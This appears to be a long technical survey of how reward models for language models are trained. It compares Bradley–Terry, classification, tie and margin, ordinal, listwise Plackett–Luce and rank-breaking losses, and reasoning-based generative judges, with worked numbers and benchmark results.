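Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback to build four datasets of cyclic preferences, in which response A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Each dataset used three qualities, such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50 to 63%. Any fixed ranking of the three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so a model that gives each response a single score could achieve at most 67%. Because the researchers constructed these cycles, the result doesn't show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

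With the same training data, the general model raised the average RewardBench score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. RewardBench tests isolated pairs, where preference cycles cannot appear, so the improvement may come from another feature of the design.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' responses with its own. After three rounds of training, the general model's policies had raw win rates 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than the Bradley–Terry policies in all four set-ups. However, the general model's policies wrote responses 17 to 65% longer, and their win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower after correcting for length. This is weak support for replacing Bradley–Terry in ordinary use, although later projects such as *General Preference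 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have continued to develop the approach.

### Dropping the pairs: plain classification

Sun and colleagues instead simplify the method. Best-of-N only requires that better responses get higher scores, so the predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate. They therefore split up the pairs, label every winner 1 and every loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. They use the classifier's output, before it is converted to a probability, as the reward. This works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, and they report that it was effective across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets.

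Under the independence condition of Pukdee and colleagues, an ideal classifier learns the same score as Bradley–Terry training. The scores differ when some responses are compared with stronger opponents than others. A good response that lost to an excellent one is labeled 0, the same as a bad response that lost to a mediocre one, because the classifier's labels don't include the opponent. Random pairing evens this out, but deliberately pairing strong responses with each other does not.

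### Ties and margins

The previous section described teams that discard ties. Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry can use them instead. The model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 requires a response to win by a threshold t:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_i-r_j-t), \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_j-r_i-t),$$

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the chances are 57% for the first response, 21% for the second and 21% for a tie. A tie label pulls the two scores together, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains: ties are most probable when the gap is small. In Davidson's model of 1970, which *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reviews, the chance of a tie is instead proportional to the geometric mean of the two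 strengths.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows analytically that a model that ignores ties misjudges the strength of preferences, and reports experiments in which including ties helped. It leaves tests on human-labelled ties to future work.

A margin loss has the same form as Rao and Kupper's formula for a win, but its threshold can differ from pair to pair. The loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), with a larger m where the annotator had a clear preference. With m = 1, the example pair has a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin restores some of the information about how strong the preference was, which a choice alone doesn't record. When numerical ratings are available, the difference regression described earlier uses that information more directly.

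### Ordinal probabilistic rewards

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. The model needs no new head, because after it reads the prompt and response, its ordinary output layer gives the probability of each digit as the next token. Training maximises the chance that a grade drawn from the winner's distribution is higher than one drawn from the loser's. If response A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, and B has a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 5, then A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. After training, the reward is the average grade, which here is 7.2 for A and 6.4 for B.

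A wide spread of grades can signal uncertainty, and two separate peaks can reflect disagreement among annotators. Preference pairs alone don't determine what a grade of 7 means, so an extra training step pushes the grades of responses labelled "good" towards 7–9, "normal" towards 4–6 and "bad" towards 1–3. This gives the scores an absolute meaning that Bradley–Terry scores lack.

The same 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks when the researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss instead. They also compared four methods on role-play conversations, using the same 7-billion-parameter backbone for each. The scores average several measures of how well a model identifies good and bad responses.

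| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The ordinal loss by itself was only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than a margin. Quality labels added more, but someone has to supply them. On the general benchmarks, where an AI system produced the labels and people lightly corrected them, using the labels slightly lowered the overall average for three of the four model sizes.

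### Why accuracy falls on unseen inputs

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace part of the problem to the loss, which keeps falling as the gap between scores widens. A score is the product of the norm (length) of the head's weight vector, the norm of the hidden state, and a measure of how closely the two point in the same direction. The head's norm starts near one and hardly changes during training, so the network can widen the gap only by changing the hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that the hidden states of winners and losers moved steadily further apart, by very uneven amounts. They argue that the resulting spread in norms makes the model overfit the training data and score new inputs unreliably.

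One test of this used ArmoRM in place of human judges. The training set had 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. On new prompts answered by the same 17 models, the Bradley–Terry model's ranking had a correlation of 0.705 with ArmoRM's (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order). On new prompts answered by four other language models, the correlation fell to 0.587. The prompts were new in both cases, so the drop came from the change in which models wrote the responses. This is a bad sign for reward models that must score responses from a changing policy.

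Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,w}+r_{i,l}\big)\right)^2$$

B is the number of pairs that the model processes in one training step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the printed formula, the penalty's gradient is the same for every response and depends only on the batch's average score, so it does not restrain individual extreme scores, although Hong and colleagues describe it as doing so. Scores of +50 and −50, for example, would incur no penalty. Because batches mix prompts at random, their averages stay near zero most reliably when each pair's average is near zero. In effect, the penalty pushes a pair's scores towards 1 and −1 rather than 9 and 7, which removes the arbitrary offset between prompts without limiting the gap between the two scores.

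The regularised models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four test conditions, and their hidden-state norms varied much less. A loss that widens gaps even more strongly did worse than plain Bradley–Terry, as the diagnosis predicts. Dividing the scores by their own magnitude should also have helped, but it did worse in every condition. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm contains useful information and should be constrained only lightly.

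With an 8-billion-parameter model and better data, the penalty changed which pairs the model got right. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that grades its pairs by difficulty. The first row shows a public Skywork model trained without the penalty.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
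| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy did not improve. Losing accuracy on easy pairs to gain it on hard ones may still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite a finding by the benchmark's creators that accuracy on hard pairs predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly does. In their own test, a small policy trained with the λ = 0.001 model won 9.0% of length-corrected comparisons against a GPT-4 baseline, compared with 8.4% for one trained with the public model. The first policy's responses were also 39% shorter than the second's.

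## Training on ranked lists

When an annotator has ranked several responses to one prompt, developers can train a scalar reward model on the ranking in two ways. Rank-breaking splits the ranking into all the pairs it implies and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair. A listwise loss treats the whole ranking as a single outcome and trains the model to give it a high probability. Both methods produce a pointwise model, which scores one response at a time, unlike the language models in the next section that can read a whole list and write out a ranking.

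### A ranking as repeated choice

The usual listwise loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which describes ranking as repeated choice. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and continues until one remains. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its strength, e^r, divided by the total strength of the responses still available. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the whole ranking:

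$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Here r_k is the score of the response in k-th place, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Ranking two responses takes only one choice, so the formula becomes e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, so their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The annotator picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, then B over C with probability 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.49. Rank-breaking instead multiplies the three pair probabilities (0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C), which gives 0.47.

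The results differ because rank-breaking treats the three comparisons as independent judgements. Independent judgements can form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and with these scores they would do so 13% of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so rank-breaking assigns some probability to impossible outcomes.

The two losses respond differently to mistakes, although the gap looks small here. The table keeps the scores at 2, 1 and 0 and changes the annotator's ranking.

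| Annotator's ranking | Plackett–Luce loss | Sum of the three pairwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (same order as the scores) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B (the lowest-scored response is best) | 2.72 | 3.75 |
| B, C, A (the highest-scored response is worst) | 3.53 | 3.75 |

In both of the lower rows, the scores get two pairs wrong by the same margins, so the pairwise losses are equal. The Plackett–Luce loss is higher when the model overrates a response than when it underrates one. An overrated response adds to the loss at every step where the annotator picks another response, while an underrated response that the annotator ranks first adds to it only once. This could suit best-of-N, which exposes users to overrated responses.

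### A ranking gives no absolute scale

Plackett–Luce scores have the same arbitrary offset as pairwise ones. Adding 100 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction in the formula by e^100, which cancels. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also notes this invariance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to repeat the common claim that pairwise models learn only differences in reward while listwise models learn an absolute scale.

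Developers who want a fixed zero point have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model before reinforcement learning so that the answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Neither a single shift for the whole model nor a listwise loss removes the offsets between prompts.

### What the full ranking loss gains in theory

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses mathematically. The analysis assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features, as if developers trained only the head on a frozen backbone, and that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Under these assumptions, the weights learned with either loss converge to the true weights, and the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) as the number of rankings,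 n, grows.

For large n, the full ranking loss has a smaller error than rank-breaking because it uses the actual probability of each ranking instead of a product over overlapping pairs. In the simplest case, where all the responses are equally good, one can calculate that rank-breaking needs about 6% more rankings to reach the same accuracy with lists of four, and about 14% more with lists of nine. Zhu and colleagues also found that the full loss had a smaller error in simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, and that the gap was wider for lists of nine than for lists of four.

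For limited data, however, the guarantees from Zhu and colleagues favour rank-breaking. Their bound on the full loss's error grows with the square of the list length, while their bound for rank-breaking does not, though they attribute this to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback failed to improve with longer lists and could even get worse. They describe their result as the first in this setting to show explicitly that longer lists reduce the data needed. Yet Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, report that in Lee, Yi and Oh's experiments rank-breaking took less computation and performed better on the same rankings.

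Neither loss corrects for responses that rarely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which always choosing the highest-scored one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons the model learned from. They propose choosing by a cautious lower estimate of each score, which penalizes rarely compared responses.

### Why InstructGPT kept each ranking together

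Rank-breaking can also cause overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through it. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs, so the model can train on the same response eight separate times, and reward models of this kind tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same data.

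The researchers therefore put all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch and averaged their losses. Each ranking then contributed to one update, and accuracy on held-out data improved. Batching the pairs also saved computation, because the network scored each response once instead of once per pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that averaging prevents prompts with many responses from dominating training. Without averaging, a ranking of nine, with its 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four. Plackett–Luce training also needs one score per response, so it has no real speed advantage over rank-breaking done this way.

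*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a different remedy. The researchers trained reward models on human ratings of research hypotheses and left out pairs that followed from others by transitivity. When they included those pairs, accuracy was near 90% on the training data but below 60% on the test data.

### Near-duplicate responses

The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the chances of picking two responses is always e^{r_i − r_j}, whatever else is in the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows how this assumption fails when a list contains near-duplicates. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" should each be chosen half the time. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at one half and split the other half between "cat" and "feline", but the model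 predicts one third for each word.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A list contains two nearly identical brief answers and one detailed answer. If annotators name only their favourite, each brief answer gets 30% of the choices and the detailed one gets 40%. A model that fits these shares gives the detailed answer the highest score, although most people prefer either brief one.

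Training on full rankings and training with rank-breaking give different predictions for the same people. The table shows the predicted share of people who prefer brief answers to detailed ones after training on unlimited data, assuming that annotators order near-duplicates at random and the model scores them equally. The correct share is 60%.

| Responses in each list | Favourite only | Plackett–Luce on the full ranking | Rank-breaking |
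|---|---|---|---|
| One brief, one detailed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two brief, one detailed | 43% | 67% | 60% |
| One brief, four detailed | 86% | 48% | 60% |

The full ranking loss gets the order right when the list has two brief answers but reverses it when the list has four detailed ones. Rank-breaking orders them correctly each time, because duplicates don't change how often a brief answer beats a detailed one in a direct comparison.

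Xu and colleagues demonstrated the reversal for favourites with reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small language model. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also labelled the preferences, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model, chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. A reward model trained on 800 lists, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, had an accuracy below 50%.

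This failure can get worse as a policy improves, because a better policy fills more of each list with the kind of response people like. If each list has four responses and 80% of all responses are of the popular kind, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a reversal whenever fewer than 66% of people prefer that kind. The risk is greatest for data from products that show several suggestions and record which one the user clicked.

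Rank-breaking can also fail when one score per answer cannot capture people's preferences. In the previous section's circular example, where two thirds of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the three answers got equal scores. Adding a copy of Y gives X another answer it usually beats and Z another it usually loses to. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of people prefer X to Z, when only 33% do.

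A training method is robust to such near-copies if adding one leaves the learned scores nearly unchanged. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard pairwise method lacks this robustness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that a weighted version of the loss is robust if preferences change smoothly with the content of the responses. A simpler precaution is to remove near-duplicates before anyone ranks the list. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* adds that if the original data were unrepresentative, new responses should sometimes change the scores, even when they resemble old ones.

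### Tests in robot control

Most direct tests come from simulated robots and vehicles, where researchers can measure whether the trained policy succeeds. An early test, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), compared learning from full rankings and from top choices alone, in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game. Full rankings led to the true reward faster, and rankings of three options did as well as top choices from five. This supports asking people to rank the options rather than only pick a favourite, but the paper does not compare the two ways of using a ranking.

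*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that builds long rankings from ordinary questions about two clips of robot behaviour. It places each new clip by comparing it with one in the middle of the ranking, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Clips that tie share a place. Ranking 100 clips this way takes at most 573 questions and gives 4,950 pairs. The same 573 questions about separate pairs would cover 1,146 clips, so LiRE gets more comparisons but from a less varied set of clips.

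Choi and colleagues tried both losses on these rankings and report that the pairwise loss did better in most cases. LiRE outperformed earlier methods on most of their robot tasks, so its advantage came from how it collected comparisons rather than from a listwise loss.

A longer list also yields more pairs per question, so a comparison of listwise with pairwise training can mix the effect of the loss with that of the amount of feedback. Katkuri and colleagues separated the two by training one reward model with the Plackett–Luce loss and another with rank-breaking, giving each four rankings per training round. The rankings came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text), which ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing a task. The table gives the trained policies' average success rates over five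 runs.

| List length | Loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Rank-breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Rank-breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | Rank-breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Rank-breaking had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, but the runs varied so much that none of the differences is reliable. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the button task with lists of five, where Plackett–Luce led by 19 points (p = 0.045). Correcting for the nine comparisons raises the p-value to 0.405.

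Longer lists did not clearly help either. A model trained on four single pairs per round reached success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, about as well as models given four rankings of five images, which imply 40 pairs. With only one ranking of three images per round, success on the drawer task fell to 49% for Plackett–Luce and 55% for rank-breaking. The choice of images made a much larger difference. In three runs with one ranking per round, picking images from different stages of the task instead of at random raised Plackett–Luce's success rate from 27% to 93%.

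### Tests on language models

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared ranking losses on text. It trained policies directly, as DPO does, so the losses acted on the policy's implicit rewards rather than on a separate reward model. For two of the three datasets, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled them by comparing every pair. The third dataset used people's rankings of three responses. The table shows how often another language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained 770-million-parameter policy's response to a reference answer.

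| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue | Human-ranked dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 67.1% | 44.8% | 25.5% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 23.5% |
| All pairs, weighted | 68.3% | 47.9% | 27.1% |

Plackett–Luce did no better than equally weighted pairs on any of the datasets. The margin of error was about one point in the first two columns. The third dataset had only 155 validation prompts, so a two-point gap there amounts to about three prompts. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, results from the two losses were within half a point of each other.

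The best loss, LiPO-λ, keeps the pairwise form but multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where ψ is a response's quality label, between 0 and 1, and τ is its current rank by the policy's own scores. Pairs with a large difference in quality count for more, as do pairs near the top. With equal differences in quality, a pair in first and second place gets 2.8 times the weight of a pair in second and third. In a human evaluation, raters picked the LiPO-λ summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for equally weighted pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. On dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%.

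Part of this gain comes from using the size of the gaps between quality labels, which the other two losses discard. The results also support collecting lists even for pairwise training, since most of the losses did better with lists than with single pairs. Only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

Newer work has extended listwise training to other kinds of feedback. In *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), Tang and Feng argue that reducing rankings to pairs can distort them, and present a way to train policies directly from a single choice among many responses or a ranking of the top few. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett–Luce reward model to rankings of language-model responses, using rubric-based features. On responses from Gemma and Qwen models, its rankings matched those of existing reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, about as closely as those models matched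 one another. The models differ in data and design as well as in loss, so this agreement does not show which loss is better. A decisive test would require training two language reward models from the same backbone on the same human rankings, one with each loss, and none of these projects reports one.

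## Training a model to reason before it judges

A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before it judges, which might check a calculation or list what a good answer needs. Developers hope this step makes judgements more accurate on hard questions. The analysis also lets people see why the model preferred a response, if the verdict is actually based on it.

### From prompted judges to trained ones

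The simplest generative judge is an ordinary language model with no further training. Developers show it a prompt and two responses and ask which is better. These judges vary a lot in quality. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that on RewardBench, GPT-4o picks the better response 86.7% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only 70.4%. A scalar Skywork model built from the same Llama reaches 92.5%.

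The probabilities a model gives to the verdicts "A" and "B" show how close its decision was, which the verdict alone doesn't. If the model gives the token (a word or piece of a word) "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, developers can use 0.8 as the score for A. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who built DeepSeek-GRM, tested this on a prompted judge that gave eight judgements per question. Weighting the votes by token probability raised the average score from 67.6 to 68.1.

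Asking a model for a critique before its verdict does not reliably make it more accurate. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, models wrote principles for judging each question before they scored the responses. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter model, from 59.1% to 64.0%, but GPT-4o went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Keeping only principles that had led to correct scores gave 68.0% for Gemma 2 and 77.8% for GPT-4o. That filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so the result shows that good principles would help, but not that a model can find them unaided, which is what training is meant to teach.

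### RM-R1 step by step

RM-R1 combines two kinds of training: imitating a stronger model's analyses, then reinforcement learning on verdicts.

1. The researchers gathered about 72,000 labelled pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. They dropped roughly 30% of their largest source, because every rejected response in that part contained a stray formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. A judge could have learned to look for the marker.
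2. For about 8,700 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an analysis and a verdict. About a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. For those, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty analysis together with the correct answer and wrote a new analysis that led to it.
3. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reproduce these analyses and verdicts token by token.
4. For each of the other 64,000 or so pairs, the model wrote seven judgements of its own. Each earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it did not. GRPO then made the better judgements more probable, with a small KL penalty for moving away from the model of step 3.

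Suppose five of the seven verdicts are right. The average reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.90, so each correct judgement gets +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If all seven verdicts agree, every judgement gets zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

The instructions tell the model to first classify the question. If it involves mathematics, code or several steps of deduction, the model solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, the model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and explains its choices. On the wine-stain prompt, it might give half the weight to whether the method removes the stain without harming the shirt, note that ironing sets the stain, and choose A over D.

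The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 81.2% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday request. The best scalar model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 78.8%. The two models learned from different data, so the gap is weak evidence of reasoning's effect.

### What the other recipes change

Four other projects, all from 2025, use reinforcement learning on verdicts but prepare the model differently.

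*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge on 22,000 synthetic response pairs, without imitation or human labels. For chat prompts, a language model distorted the request and answered the distorted version, producing a plausible but worse response to the original. For mathematics, the rejected response had a wrong final answer.

*Reward Reasoning Model* also uses reinforcement learning without first training on examples of judging, with about 420,000 pairs. Its models, called RRMs, start from versions of Qwen that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Li and colleagues tried the same starting point for RM-R1, and the average hardly changed (81.5%). Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9% on RM-Bench, which has many mathematics and code problems, but fell from 73.0% to 69.8% on RMB.

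*Think-RM* (2025) starts with a language model that has no special skill at reasoning about preferences, fine-tunes it on selected long analyses, and then applies reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

DeepSeek-GRM learns from its own judgements instead of a stronger model's. The researchers sampled several judgements for each question and discarded the wrong ones, along with questions that the model always got right. They showed the model the best response in advance for some samples, which produced more correct judgements but also some critiques that skipped the analysis. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes principles, a critique and a score from 1 to 10 for every response. It earns +1 only if the best response gets the highest score, with no ties.

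| Model | Examples to imitate first | Responses seen at once | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 8,700 analyses from Claude and o3 | Two | A choice |
| J1 | None | Two, or one in a variant | A choice, or a score |
| RRM | None of judging | Two | A choice |
| Think-RM | Selected long analyses | Two | A choice |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own correct judgements | One or more | A score for each |

### Which step matters

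Two of the projects report enough experiments to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. The scores in the two rows come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Model and test | Neither step | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters, RewardBench | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion parameters, average of four test scores | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

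Either step alone delivered more than half of the total gain, so they partly substitute for each other. Chen, Li and colleagues describe reinforcement learning alone as insufficient, yet it gave RM-R1 5.0 of the 5.6 points. Their better argument is that the reward of a 14-billion-parameter model fell sharply near the end of training without imitation first, but rose smoothly with it.

The structure of the analysis also affects scores. Removing the principles from DeepSeek-GRM lowered its score by 2.4 points. In RM-R1, asking for a rubric raised the score by 0.6 points over plain reinforcement learning, and classifying the question first added another 0.7.

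J1 and an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, were trained on the same artificial pairs, which allows a comparison of two ways to learn from verdicts. EvalPlanner used two rounds of DPO, which learns from judgements collected beforehand, while J1 learns from judgements it generates during training. On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers, J1 scored 59.8 to EvalPlanner's 54.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 69.6 to 67.9 with 70 billion. On RewardBench, the 70-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored half a point higher than J1.

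Small differences in such tables call for caution. In the J1 paper, Whitehouse and colleagues compared two rewards for wrong verdicts, zero and a negative value. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, the two schemes should produce the same updates. Yet accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a test with only 205 pairs. Two runs of nearly the same method can evidently differ by several points on some benchmarks, although accuracy on RewardBench changed by only 0.3 points.

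### Does the written analysis help?

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests the effect of reasoning by comparing its reward reasoning models (RRMs) with DirectJudge, which was trained from the same starting model on the same data but outputs only the verdict.

| RewardBench category | DirectJudge, 7 billion | RRM, 7 billion | DirectJudge, 32 billion | RRM, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
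| Difficult chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Average | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Almost all of the benefit was in the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. In the other categories, the written analysis made little difference or lowered scores. The smaller model lost four to five points on safety, and the larger one lost four to five on difficult chat. On PandaLM Test, where people wrote and compared the responses, the RRMs agreed with the human labels two to three points more often than DirectJudge.

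RM-R1's comparison favours reasoning more strongly. Its verdict-only version averaged 77.4% across the three benchmarks, against 81.2% for the full model. Most of that gap came from RMB (65.9% against 73.0%), and almost none from RewardBench. A version trained to imitate fewer than 9,000 analyses averaged 79.2%, also better than the verdict-only version, which was trained on all 72,000 pairs. However, the analyses came from Claude and o3, so training on them also transferred some of those stronger models' knowledge.

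Models trained to judge tend to be more accurate when they can write longer analyses. When Chen, Li and colleagues varied the output limit of a 14-billion-parameter model from 512 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose with the limit, and the RRMs showed the same trend. But a model that reasons at length isn't necessarily a better judge if it hasn't been trained for the task. On 300 RewardBench questions, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a smaller model trained only to imitate filtered judgements.

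None of these tests uses a scalar model, but Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same backbone as DeepSeek-GRM and compatible data. It averaged 68.6, against 69.9 for DeepSeek-GRM. The scalar model scored much higher on PPE questions with checkable answers (66.7 against 59.8) but much lower on RMB (57.9 against 69.0). DeepSeek-GRM writes fairly ordinary critiques, and its developers suggest that longer reasoning could close the gap on checkable questions.

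### Position bias and judges that see one response

A judge that sees two responses can favour one because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. Researchers measure this bias by running every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counting how often the verdict changes and how often both verdicts are right.

Ordinary accuracy can hide position bias. If the order of responses is random, a judge that always picks the first response is right 50% of the time, the same as a judge that picks at random. If each pair is judged in both orders, the random judge gets both verdicts right for 25% of pairs, while the judge that always picks the first response never does.

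Whitehouse and colleagues tested several 8-billion-parameter judges this way on PPE questions with checkable answers.

| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes, or tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompted with pairs | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| J1, pairs in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1, reward only if both orders are right | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
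| J1, one response at a time | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Showing the model each pair in both orders during training was not enough to stop it from changing its verdict when the order was swapped. Rewarding it only when it got both orders right reduced these reversals and barely lowered ordinary accuracy. Increasing the model's size also helped. The 70-billion-parameter J1 was right in both orders for 61.2% of pairs and changed its verdict for 21.9%.

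The last row of the table is a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately from 0 to 10 and so cannot have position bias. It learned from the same pairwise labels, receiving a reward when it gave the preferred response the higher score. PaTaRM and IRPM also train pointwise judges from pairwise labels.

On these questions, seeing both responses at once brought no clear gain in accuracy. The pointwise judge was right on about 58.5% of pairs with ties broken at random, and the pairwise judges were right on 58 to 59%, averaged over the two orders. With 70 billion parameters, the figures were about 72% for pointwise and 73% for pairwise. The pointwise judge's apparent ten-point lead over the best pairwise one depends on the counting method. The pointwise judge was more consistent, and its analyses were shorter (300 to 400 tokens, compared with about 500).

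A pointwise judge also scales better to many responses than a pairwise judge. If both wrote analyses as long as J1's, a pointwise judge would generate about 22,000 tokens to score the 64 responses in one GRPO group. A pairwise judge that compared every pair would need 2,016 comparisons and about a million tokens.

Listwise judges avoid repeated calls by evaluating all the responses together. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the responses between samples to offset position bias. RewardAnything judges responses against principles that the user states in words, so a user who wants brief answers can write that as a principle instead of collecting new preference labels. However, a listwise judge has to read the whole list and discuss every response in a single output.

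### Voting

Developers can sample several judgements from a generative judge and combine them, taking the majority verdict if the judge is pairwise and adding or averaging the scores if it is pointwise. Adding or averaging also makes ties rarer, since the sum of eight scores from 1 to 10 can take 73 values, compared with ten for a single score.

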